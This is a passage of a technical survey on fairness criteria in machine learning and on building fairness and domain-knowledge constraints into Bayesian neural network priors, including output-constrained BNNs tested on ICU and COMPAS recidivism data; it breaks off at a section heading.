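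If G combines A and Y, high worst-group accuracy implies approximate equalised odds. For example, if all four groups have an accuracy of at least 95%, the true-positive rates and the false-positive rates can each differ by at most 5 percentage points. The converse is false, because a model that rejects everyone satisfies equalised odds exactly but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### Comparing individuals

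Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each person, not only for group averages. Their definition of individual fairness requires, for every pair of people x′ and x″,

D(M(x′), M(x″)) ≤ d(x′, x″)

M(x) is the model's probability distribution over outcomes for person x, and D measures how far apart two such distributions are. The similarity metric d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Work on neural networks often uses a version with two tolerances, as in Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*:

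if d(x′, x″) ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ

The tolerance ε determines which people count as similar, and δ is the largest difference in output allowed between them. With δ = 0.05, two similar applicants may receive probabilities of 0.70 and 0.74, but not 0.70 and 0.80. *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Doherty, Wicker and colleagues, 2023) applies the condition to the posterior predictive of a BNN.

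Applying the definition requires a metric d. Dwork and colleagues call choosing it one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Benussi and colleagues learn theirs from data. One option is a weighted distance that gives protected features zero weight, so that two people who differ only in those features count as identical. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)), where the matrix S allows a difference in one feature to offset a difference in another.

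The fairness condition also covers pairs of people who appear in no dataset, so sampling cannot guarantee that it holds, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out. Benussi and colleagues therefore compute bounds that hold over the whole input space.

Individual fairness limits the parity gap only when the two groups are similar under the metric d. Dwork and colleagues proved that an individually fair model's parity gap is at most the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that members of one group would have to move to reproduce the distribution of the other. Suppose skill has the same spread in both groups but its means are 0.5 apart, and d is one fifth of the difference in skill. The parity gap is then at most 0.1.

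Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where they belong to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's other features and U for unobserved background factors. The subscript A←a′ means setting the group to a′ in a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. To compute the right-hand side, one infers U from what is known about the person, changes the group, and recalculates every feature the group affects and then the prediction. Changing only the group entry in the network's input would miss the group's effects on other features. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) uses an approximate version that allows a difference of up to δ.

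In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group like red cars more than others do, but are no more aggressive. Let U be aggressiveness, with variance 1, and let the accident rate equal U. Let the preference for red be X = U + A, where A is 0 or 1 for two groups of equal size. A linear regression on both X and A predicts X − A, which equals U and does not depend on the group. A regression on X alone has slope 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because the group adds 0.25 to the variance of X. Hiding the group from the model therefore creates unfairness in this example, because the model predicts an average accident rate 0.8 higher for group 1 although the true averages are equal.

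### What one must know to check each requirement

| Requirement | What one evaluates | True labels needed? | Other knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small input gradient | One input at a time | No | Which features to ignore |
| Individual fairness | Every pair of inputs | No | A similarity metric |
| Demographic parity | Rates in a population | No | Group membership |
| Equalised odds | Error rates in a population | Yes | Group membership |
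| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracies in a population | Yes | Group membership |
| Counterfactual fairness | One person and their counterfactual versions | No | A causal model |

These needs determine which methods can use a requirement. Sam and colleagues, for example, express knowledge as a loss φ(h, x), a non-negative number computed from a network h and one unlabelled input x. A penalty on the input gradient fits this form directly.

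Demographic parity needs no labels, but it cannot be expressed as a separate non-negative penalty for each person. The parity gap is an average in which members of group 1 count positively and members of group 0 negatively, and a network is fair when these contributions cancel. Non-negative penalties cannot cancel, so one has to compute the gap over a whole batch of people and penalise the result. This is noisy for small batches. With 50 people from each group and a positive rate of 30% in both, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, although the real gap is zero.

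Equalised odds and worst-group accuracy are hard to encode in a prior because they depend on the labels, and a prior is supposed to come before the labels. Sam and colleagues leave losses that use labels as a possible extension. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a prior for worst-group accuracy from a small dataset with both labels and group membership.

Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, which more data of the same kind cannot replace. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the most accurate score adds a bonus for group membership to a feature such as a driving record. In the second, the most accurate score is a person's income, which differs between groups and directly affects whether they repay a loan. The first score looks like profiling, much more so than the second. But the joint distribution of group, label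 and score is identical in both worlds, so no test based on those three quantities can distinguish them. Adding the features to the test helps only if someone knows what they mean or what causes them.

A causal model is itself uncertain. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) notes that counterfactual fairness is defined relative to the true causal model of the world, but in practice people fit a model they hope approximates it.

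### Calibration and equal error rates

Other requirements concern how far people can trust a prediction. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group are actually positive. For yes-or-no predictions, the corresponding requirement is predictive parity, or equal precision, which means that the same share of positive predictions must be correct in each group. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments, reports that healthcare increasingly prioritises this criterion.

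Calibration and equal error rates conflicted in COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, 2016) and Chouldechova (*Fair prediction with disparate impact*, 2017) independently proved that such conflicts are generally unavoidable when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with a positive label.

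The argument by Kleinberg and colleagues takes only a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, s₀ the average score of its true negatives, and s₁ the average score of its true positives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

(1 − p)s₀ + p s₁ = p, which gives s₀ = (1 − s₁) p/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues' version of equal error rates requires s₀ and s₁ to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, so the predictions must be perfect. They also proved that nearly satisfying all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

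For yes-or-no predictions, Chouldechova derives an identity that links the base rate p, the precision (PPV), the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model correctly identifies 80% of the actual positives in each.

| | Group 0 | Group 1, with equal precision | Group 1, with equal error rates |
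|---|---|---|---|
| True positives in the group | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct positive predictions | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong positive predictions | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictions | 50% | 20% | 32% |

Group 1 can match group 0 in precision or false-positive rate but not both, and demographic parity fails either way. Under equalised odds, the parity gap equals the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. This gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the prediction is unrelated to the label.

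The base rates in the COMPAS data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the identity, if precision and true-positive rates were equal for the two groups, the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes an exception for yes-or-no predictions, where a model that never makes a false positive can have equal precision and equal error rates across groups even if it misses some true positives. Few real models avoid false positives entirely. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) tries to achieve demographic parity, equal true- and false-positive rates and predictive parity together, but no useful model can meet all four exactly when base rates differ. When a prior includes penalties for conflicting requirements,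 their multipliers determine how far the resulting networks fall short of each requirement.

### Ignoring a group versus equalising outcomes

The requirement to ignore a protected feature and the requirement to equalise outcomes lead to different priors, which is easiest to see in a model with two weights. Suppose a hiring model gives each applicant the score

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is skill and x₂ is the group (0 or 1). Average skill is 0.5 higher in group 1, so the average scores of the two groups differ by

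g = 0.5w₁ + w₂

The two weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, so the gap g has variance 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.12.

One penalty discourages reliance on the group by multiplying the prior by exp(−12w₂²), and the other discourages unequal average scores by multiplying it by exp(−12g²). If a quantity z, here w₂ or g, has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance v, its density is proportional to exp(−z²/(2v)). Multiplying this density by exp(−12z²) gives another Gaussian, with variance 1/(1/v + 24).

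For the feature-importance penalty, z is w₂ and v is 1. The variance of w₂ falls to 1/25 = 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.20. The penalty does not affect w₁, so the gap has variance 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 and standard deviation 0.54.

For the parity penalty, z is g and v is 1.25. The variance of g falls to 1/(0.8 + 24) = 0.040, a standard deviation of 0.20. To find the new variance of w₂, we can use u = w₁ − 0.5w₂, which has variance 1.25 and is independent of g under the original prior. The penalty does not change the distribution of u. Since w₂ = 0.8g − 0.4u, its variance is now 0.64 × 0.040 + 0.16 × 1.25 = 0.226, a standard deviation of 0.48.

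| Prior | Std. dev. of w₁ (skill) | Std. dev. of w₂ (group) | Std. dev. of g (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Feature-importance penalty | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Parity penalty | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Both penalties | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The probability that the average scores differ by more than 0.5 is still 35% with the feature-importance penalty, but about 1% with the parity penalty.

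Ignoring a protected feature and equalising outcomes are different constraints, and neither implies the other, however large the multipliers on their penalties. As the multiplier on w₂² grows, w₂ goes to zero, but the standard deviation of the gap never drops below 0.50 because the groups still differ in skill. As the multiplier on g² grows, the gap goes to zero, but the standard deviation of w₂ never drops below 0.45. A model with no gap has w₂ = −0.5w₁, so if it rewards skill, it must lower the scores of group 1 to compensate. Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern when they imposed equalised odds on the score based on income, and called it "corrective discrimination".

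Satisfying both exactly requires w₁ = 0, which gives everyone the same score regardless of skill. Dwork and colleagues encountered a similar problem with an advertiser who shows better loan offers to people with better credit. When nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores, requiring both parity and similar treatment of similar people leaves little choice but to treat everyone the same.

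Individual fairness can correspond to either penalty, depending on the metric d. If d compares only skill, two equally skilled applicants from different groups count as identical, and their scores differ by w₂. If d compares each applicant's skill with their own group's average, an applicant in group 0 counts as identical to one in group 1 with 0.5 more skill, and their scores differ by g. Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the metric in this way and connect it to the view that unequal access to resources leaves some people's potential undeveloped.

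In counterfactual fairness, the same choice depends on why the groups differ in skill. If belonging to a group affects a person's skill, for example through unequal schooling, changing the person's group changes their score by g. If the groups differ in skill only because of who happened to apply, the score changes by w₂.

For linear models there is a way to turn the parity penalty into an ordinary prior on one weight. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, first regress the other features on the protected ones and keep only the residuals, the part that the protected features do not explain linearly. In the hiring example, the residual of skill is x₁ − 0.5x₂, up to a constant, and the score becomes

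f = w₁(x₁ − 0.5x₂) + g x₂

The weight on the group now equals the gap in average scores between groups, so a narrow Gaussian prior on that weight directly favours equal average scores. Panero and colleagues work with linear and generalised linear models partly because they can verify the resulting posteriors, which they consider harder to do for BNNs.

This method does not work for a nonlinear network. The residuals have the same mean in both groups but may differ in other ways, and hidden units can use those differences to recover the group. Even without hidden units, equal means do not ensure equal acceptance rates. If the residual has standard deviation 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, a model that accepts everyone more than one unit above average accepts 16% of group 0 and 31% of group 1. In a network with many layers, no single weight equals the gap, so a prior that favours parity has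 to depend on the network's outputs.

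## Priors that restrict the output for given inputs

Knowledge about a network's outputs is easiest to state as a rule for particular inputs. A doctor may know, for example, that patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate in their blood need treatment for low blood pressure. In *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2019) turned rules like this into a prior. In 2020 they extended this "output-constrained BNN" (OC-BNN) with formal definitions, a version of the prior learned in advance, and tests that included fairness.

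### Stating a rule

A rule consists of a region of inputs, C_x, and a set of outputs, C_y(x), for each input x in that region. A positive constraint requires the output to lie in the set, and a negative constraint forbids the output from lying in it. The set can vary with the input, as in the rule xy ≥ 0, which requires the output to have the same sign as the input.

A BNN spreads its predictions over many outputs, so it can obey a rule to a greater or lesser degree. It "ε-satisfies" a positive constraint if, for every x in C_x,

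P(y ∈ C_y(x) | x) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is an average over networks. With ε = 0.05, at least 95% of the predicted probability must fall on allowed outputs, at every input in the region. With ε = 0 the constraint is "hard", and no forbidden output may have any probability. A rule can also prescribe a whole distribution D(x) for each input, in which case the BNN's prediction must lie within a distance ε of it.

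### Turning the rule into a prior

The conditional version of the prior multiplies an ordinary prior p(w) by a score for obedience. A region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the program samples some of them, x₁ to xₙ, and computes

p_C(w) ∝ p(w) · g(f_w(x₁)) · … · g(f_w(xₙ))

where f_w(x) is the output of the network with weights w, and g is large when that output obeys the rule.

For classification, g is the density of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. If the network assigns class k the probability pₖ, g is proportional to the product of pₖ^(αₖ − 1) over all classes, with a large α for allowed classes and a small one for the rest. In an intensive-care test from 2020, Yang and colleagues used α = 40 for "treat" and α = 2 for "do not treat". A network that assigns treatment the probability p therefore scores p³⁹(1 − p). At a single sampled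 input, a network with p = 0.9 scores about 6,000 times as high as one with p = 0.7.

The same expression is the likelihood of 40 labelled patients with identical measurements, 39 of whom received treatment. The prior therefore works like invented training examples, and enough real examples can outweigh it.

For a numerical output whose correct value is known, g can be a Gaussian centred on that value. For a forbidden range of outputs, Yang and colleagues use a negative-exponential form, which replaces the product of scores with

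exp(−γ · average of c(xᵢ, f_w(xᵢ)))

Here γ sets the strength of the rule, and c is close to zero for allowed outputs and large for forbidden ones. If the forbidden range runs from a to b, then

c = s(a − y) · s(y − b), with s(z) = (1 + tanh(−15z)) (1 + tanh(−2z))

The function s changes smoothly, so gradient-based methods can move out of the forbidden range. If outputs between 1 and 2.5 are forbidden and γ is 10,000, a network with a constant output of 0.5 keeps 99.4% of its prior density. A network with a constant output of 1.75 has its density multiplied by exp(−145,000), which is effectively zero.

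Inference needs no new algorithm, because log p_C(w) replaces log p(w). Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, object that the normalizing constant of p_C is often hard to compute and sometimes does not exist. Sampling and particle methods do not need its value, however, because they use only the gradient of log p_C, which does not depend on the constant. For the negative-exponential form, the constant always exists because the extra factor never exceeds 1.

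### Learning the prior in advance

The conditional prior has a running cost, since every step of inference has to evaluate the network on the sampled inputs as well as on the data. The amortised version moves this work to the start. It takes a Gaussian prior with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight, and adjusts these numbers until the networks drawn from the prior make the prescribed predictions:

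(μ*, σ*) = argmin E_x [ distance( p_{μ,σ}(y | x), D(x) ) ]

The result is an ordinary Gaussian prior. It can be reused for any later dataset to which the same rule and architecture apply, without evaluating the rule again.

To avoid drawing many networks at each step, Yang and colleagues approximate the prior's prediction. For a yes-or-no output the approximation is

p(y = 1 | x) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

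where σ is now the sigmoid function, m is the score at the mean weights before the sigmoid, and v is the variance of that score under the prior. With m = 2, the probability is 0.88 if v = 0 but only 0.71 if v = 10. A prior that demands confident predictions must therefore hold the weights close to particular values. Independent Gaussians also leave out correlations between weights, which, as Kobialka and colleagues found, contain much of what a network has learned.

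### Tests on patients and human movement

Yang and colleagues tested clinical rules on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The networks predicted whether doctors would treat a patient for low blood pressure, with drugs or with fluids. The 2019 rule required treatment whenever mean blood pressure fell below 65. The 2020 test used two rules, one requiring treatment if lactate was high and bicarbonate was low, and the other if creatinine and urea nitrogen were high and urine output was low. The table gives the share of predictions that broke the rules.

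| Rules | Training data included cases the rules cover? | Ordinary BNN | OC-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure (2019) | Yes | 0.132 | 0.126 |
| Blood pressure (2019) | No | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Lactate and creatinine (2020) | No | 0.783 | 0.136 |

The prior had almost no effect when the training data included cases covered by the rule. More than half of the 298,000 training examples in the 2019 test were such cases, and they outweighed the invented cases. Yang and colleagues regard this as correct Bayesian behaviour. It is correct for uncertain medical knowledge, but it is a serious weakness for a fairness rule meant to override biased data.

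The training data in the 2020 test excluded all the cases covered by the rules, so the ordinary BNN had to extrapolate to them and was usually wrong. The constrained network still violated a rule at about one in seven of the 5,000 points sampled from the region. On ordinary test patients, its accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary BNN's (0.706 against 0.738), but its F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, was higher (0.290 against 0.222).

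Enforcing the constraint reduced accuracy more in a test on human movement. The models predicted shoulder angles a sixth of a second ahead, and the constraint ruled out angles outside the range seen in the recordings. It reduced the probability assigned to those angles from 18.4% to less than 0.001%, but the typical error on test movements rose by two thirds. Yang and colleagues describe the predictive performance of the models with and without the constraint as similar, but these errors do not support that description.

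The prior makes violations improbable but cannot exclude them, so Yang and colleagues propose rejection sampling, which discards every posterior network that breaks the rule. In a toy problem with one input variable, they forbade outputs between 1 and 2.5 whenever the input lay between −1 and 1. Rejection sampling discarded all 100 networks drawn from the ordinary posterior but only 4% of the constrained networks, even though the constrained prior applied the rule at only five sampled inputs.

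Rejection is therefore practical when the prior already prevents most violations of the rule, at least in a problem this small. It could be much more wasteful in the intensive-care test. A network is rejected if it breaks the rule anywhere, so the share of networks rejected could be far higher than the share of points at which their average prediction is wrong.

### The recidivism test

To test fairness, Yang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the high-risk labels that COMPAS, the risk tool from the previous section, gave to 6,172 defendants in Florida. They regarded these labels as racially biased and wanted the prior to correct them. Their rule applies to every possible defendant:

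P(high-risk | x) = recorded two-year recidivism of x

The right-hand side is 1 if the records show a new arrest within two years and 0 otherwise. They used the amortised prior but shrank its fitted variances by a factor of 30 to 40 before training, which made it much harder for the data to outweigh the rule. Because the dataset was small, they measured the results on the training data.

Two versions of the 2020 work give different numbers. In one, with race among the inputs, the ordinary BNN labelled 35.5% of Black defendants and 10.8% of other defendants high-risk. The constrained network labelled 33.5% and 30.6%, and its accuracy fell from 0.837 to 0.708. The other version reports a larger loss of accuracy:

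| Network | Accuracy | F1 | Black defendants labelled high-risk | Others labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with race | 0.818 | 0.556 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Constrained, with race | 0.568 | 0.239 | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary, without race | 0.806 | 0.557 | 35.0% | 14.8% |
| Constrained, without race | 0.525 | 0.320 | 54.4% | 48.0% |

Removing race from the inputs left most of the ordinary network's gap, whereas the constraint removed most or all of it. Yang and colleagues expected accuracy to fall because it was measured as agreement with labels they consider biased.

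The nearly equal rates are still puzzling, because the rule does not require them. In the slightly larger sample used in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 51% of Black defendants and 38% of all others were arrested again within two years. A network that followed the rule exactly would therefore have a parity gap of about 13 percentage points, but would satisfy equalised odds with respect to recorded recidivism.

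In the table's version with race, the constrained network's rates were probably equal because its predictions had little to do with either the COMPAS labels or the arrest records. The ordinary network's results imply that COMPAS labelled about 18.5% of the defendants high-risk. Picking 40% of defendants at random would therefore give about 56% agreement with COMPAS and an F1 score of 0.25. The constrained network scored about the same, with 56.8% and 0.24. COMPAS scores do predict new arrests to some extent, so a network that followed the arrest records closely should have agreed with COMPAS more often than chance.

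In the version with an accuracy of 0.708, the constrained network beat chance, which would have given about 0.61. But its high-risk rates of 33.5% and 30.6% are also well below 51% and 38%. Neither set of results shows that the network learned the rule, so the fall in the parity gap is weak evidence that the method can enforce fairness.

The rule also depends on two-year recidivism, which ProPublica defines as a new arrest in the two years after a defendant is scored. An output rule can refer only to the network's inputs, so Yang and colleagues made recidivism one of the nine input features. The test can show how a prior competes with biased labels, but no court could use such a network to assess risk, because nobody knows at scoring whether the defendant will be arrested again.

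### Why a rule about single inputs cannot express parity

Yang and colleagues introduce demographic parity with a toy hiring problem. In the biased training data, members of one group are hired if their skill is at least 0.2, and members of the other only if it is at least 0.8. The constraint sets the probability of hiring equal to skill, and the constrained BNN learns to treat equally skilled applicants alike. But this constraint requires the model to ignore group membership, which does not ensure demographic parity. As in the previous section's hiring model, the groups' average results still differ if their average skill does.

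The form of the rule causes this problem, whatever the target. Suppose there are four applicants, two from each group, and the network predicts yes or no for each. Parity holds if the network accepts the same number from each group, which is true of 6 of the 16 possible sets of predictions. Now suppose a rule specifies the allowed predictions for each applicant separately. If it allows both predictions for even one applicant, the network can change that prediction alone and break parity. To guarantee parity, the rule has to fix all four predictions, which excludes five of the six sets that satisfy parity.

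A rule about single inputs can therefore only fix in advance one set of predictions that satisfies parity. Whoever writes the rule must know what those predictions should be, which is far more than they would need to know to require parity itself. Whether the predictions satisfy parity also depends on who applies. If two more people from one group join the four, the fixed predictions stay the same but the group rates may no longer match.

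The same reasoning applies to input gradients, because they depend on how the output changes between neighbouring inputs, and an output rule restricts the output at each input separately. A network with the same output for everyone has a gradient of zero, whatever that output is, so a rule that accepts all such networks must allow every output at every input and therefore forbids nothing. Narrowing the allowed range does not guarantee small gradients. For example, the function 0.5 + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays between 0.49 and 0.51, but its gradient reaches 10.

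Yang and colleagues used a constraint on outputs to indirectly address sensitivity to a feature in a credit-scoring test. They wanted to reduce how much people under 35 would have to lower their credit use, as a share of their credit limit, to avoid a prediction of financial distress. They could not constrain this amount directly, so they constrained the network to predict "no distress" for young people even when their credit use was high.

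Among young people, the average difference in credit use between those predicted to get into difficulty and those predicted not to was 0.419 for an ordinary BNN and 0.379 for the constrained one, with almost the same accuracy (0.890 and 0.895). In the real outcomes, the difference between the two groups was 0.287. An ordinary BNN trained without any young people did worse, at 0.529. The rule closed less than a third of the gap between the ordinary BNN and the real outcomes, and it did so by prescribing a prediction that is wrong for young people who do get into difficulty.

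### Recorded recidivism as a standard of fairness

When a rule requires a target for each person, any error in the target becomes part of the prior. The target in the recidivism test is re-arrest, which has the flaw that Kusner and colleagues pointed out in arrest records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the bias of COMPAS to the use of re-arrest as a stand-in for re-offending.

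The size and even the direction of the bias are harder to establish. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with the offender's race, among other things. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalysed the COMPAS data and found that, if both groups truly offend at the same rate, the disparities in COMPAS's errors may be larger than those measured from arrests. The prior of Yang and colleagues may therefore replace one biased label with another, in which case a much stronger prior would only make the model reproduce the second bias more closely.

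The data also contain a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest. This left 998 recidivists in the file who should have been dropped, and raised the recorded recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Yang and colleagues followed ProPublica's processing steps, so the error alters the group rates that result from following their rule, which again depend on who is in the sample. The rule for each individual is unaffected because every arrest in the file did happen.

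### Criticism and later work

NeurIPS reviewers raised several of these limits in their reviews of *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), which presents the full version of the method. One called the method "in essence" regularisation and asked for a bound on ε, since the user can define this tolerance but neither version of the prior guarantees it. Another considered the lack of comparison with competing constraint methods a major drawback. A third thought the method was closer to Lorenzi and Filippone's earlier work on deep Gaussian processes than the authors admitted. The meta-reviewer was more favourable and praised the method's practical value for BNNs.

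Huang and colleagues add that the method mostly handles rules about being inside or outside a region and cannot decide how much weight to give each of several constraints. Users can set α or γ separately for each rule, but they have to find good values by hand. Huang and colleagues' own method constrains the posterior instead and adjusts the weights automatically. Sam and colleagues, who reuse the two clinical rules from 2020, describe the OC-BNN as a special case of their own framework that is "not easily applicable" to most of their tasks. Those tasks include group fairness and ignoring an image's background, neither of which can be expressed as a rule about single inputs.

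A limited literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that directly extends the OC-BNN. The closest is *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026), which requires a BNN's outputs to satisfy linear equations such as an energy balance. It corrects each prediction and does not change the weight prior. Suppose a network predicts two quantities as 3 and 5, with variances 1 and 3, and they must add up to 10. The correction divides the missing 2 in proportion to the variances, so the predictions become 3.5 and 6.5.

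They also give the equation a tolerance and learn it from data. On simulated batteries, the median violation fell more than a hundredfold for a voltage law and more than ten-thousandfold for a heat balance, while accuracy stayed similar. The model learned a very small tolerance for the voltage law, but for the heat balance the learned distribution of the tolerance was almost identical to its prior, so the data gave little information about how strictly to enforce that equation. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) applies the same correction to networks that predict a mean and a covariance. Both methods correct the prediction for one input at a time, so they cannot express parity or a limit on gradients either.

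## Priors that penalise sensitivity or poor group performance

Neither input gradients nor group accuracies fit a rule about single outputs, but a program can measure either for a given network and summarise it as one number. Let φ(w) be such a number, a domain-knowledge loss that is zero when the network with weights w fits the knowledge and positive when it does not. A penalty prior makes networks with a large φ less probable:

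p_λ(w) = p(w) exp(−λφ(w)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = ∫ p(w) exp(−λφ(w)) dw

Here p(w) is an ordinary prior (usually an isotropic Gaussian), λ is a multiplier, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The feature-importance penalty in the two-weight hiring model had this form, with φ = w₂² and λ = 12.

### What the multiplier does

Raising φ by 0.1 multiplies a network's prior density by exp(−0.1λ), which is 0.37 for λ = 10 and 0.00005 for λ = 100. How much this matters after training depends on the amount of data. Suppose that breaking a rule improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 per training example and raises φ by 0.5. With λ = 100 the penalty is 50, so the posterior favours breaking the rule only when there are more than 5,000 examples. For a rule to hold against biased data, λ therefore has to increase as the dataset grows.

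Inference with a fixed λ does not require computing Z(λ). As with the output-constrained prior, Z(λ) drops out of the gradient of log p_λ(w), and in variational inference it only shifts the ELBO by a constant.

Learning λ from the data is much harder. The joint posterior is

p(w, λ | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w) exp(−λφ(w)) p(λ) / Z(λ)

where p(λ) is a prior on the multiplier. If a program drops Z(λ) and p(λ) is flat, the right-hand side is largest at λ = 0 for every network that breaks the rule at all, so the program would switch the rule off. Alberts and Bilionis warn that dropping the constant biases inference in their kernel-based prior, and keep λ fixed in their own examples. In the hiring model the constant is simple, Z(λ) = 1/√(1 + 2λ). For a network with w₂ = 0.2, the factor exp(−0.04λ)/Z(λ) peaks at λ = 12, whereas exp(−0.04λ) alone peaks at zero.

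For a real network, Z(λ) is an integral over all the weights. One can avoid computing it by using the slope of the log evidence:

d/dλ log p(D | λ) = E_prior[φ] − E_posterior[φ]

Both averages are over networks drawn at the current λ, so each adjustment of λ requires draws from the penalty prior as well as from the posterior. Vidal, De Bortoli and colleagues do this for image restoration in *Maximum likelihood estimation of regularisation parameters in high-dimensional inverse problems* (2019). They use two Markov chains and find that one draw from each per step is enough, but they assume convex penalties, and penalties on a neural network's behaviour are generally not convex in its weights. They also give a closed form for the slope of log Z(λ) when the penalty scales as a fixed power of its argument, as norms do, but penalties on a network's gradients or accuracy rarely scale this way.

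The exchange algorithm in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) makes the constant cancel. Applied to a penalty prior with flat p(λ) and symmetric proposals, it proposes a new value λ′, draws a fresh network w′ from the penalty prior at λ′, and accepts with probability

min(1, exp[(λ′ − λ)(φ(w′) − φ(w))])

The difficulty is the fresh draw, which must come exactly from a distribution that is itself hard to sample.

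For fairness, it may also be better not to learn λ at all, because learning can weaken the rule when it is meant to override biased labels. If the labels favour networks that break the rule, the posterior average of φ exceeds the prior average, so the slope is negative and λ falls. Panero and colleagues instead set an "unfairness budget" for their linear models, which caps the share of the predictor's variance that the protected features may account for. Such a budget gives the user a target for λ that does not depend on which networks the labels favour.

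### Pushing an input along a guiding function

In 2019, Du and colleagues proposed controlled direct effect priors, which penalise sensitivity to a "guiding function" g(x) that measures some aspect of the input. If g is the brightness of a photograph, a classifier that separates day from night should give a higher output as g increases, while one that separates cats from dogs should not respond to g. The guiding function can be a raw feature, an expert's formula or the output of another trained model. Using a trained model allows rules about concepts that no single input feature represents.

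The method imagines a small push:

push(x, g) = the permitted input x′ within distance ε of x that has the largest g(x′)

The controlled direct effect is the resulting change in the network's output, f(push(x, g)) − f(x). A network is locally invariant to g if this effect is zero at every input, and locally monotone if the effect is never negative.

Finding the push exactly takes a separate optimisation for every input, so Du and colleagues approximate it with gradients. Near x, g is almost linear, and the step of length ε that raises it most is s = ε∇g/‖∇g‖. The network's output changes by about ∇f · s, which gives

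effect ≈ ε ∇f · ∇g / ‖∇g‖ = ε ‖∇f‖ cos(∇f, ∇g)

They then drop the factor ε‖∇f‖ and define φ for invariance as the average of cos²(∇f, ∇g) over inputs. For monotonicity, they count only inputs where the cosine is negative. Each rule has its own multiplier and set of inputs, which can include unlabelled data or exclude regions where the rule should not apply.

Flattening f shrinks the product ∇f · ∇g but not the cosine between the two gradients. In the hiring model with g = x₂, the squared product is w₂² and the squared cosine is w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²). Dividing the weights (1, 0.5) by ten lowers the squared product from 0.25 to 0.0025 but leaves the squared cosine at 0.2. The squared cosine falls only if the network relies less on the group relative to skill.

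A drawback is that an input where f barely responds to any feature counts as much as one where it responds strongly. With only one input feature, the cosine is always 1 or −1, so in that case Du and colleagues penalise the gradient of f without normalising it.

*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) uses the same penalty to make the members of an ensemble differ, and gives it a statistical interpretation. Adding a very small amount of Gaussian noise to x changes f and g, and the correlation between these changes equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The changes are independent when the gradients are perpendicular.

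### Tests of the guiding-function prior

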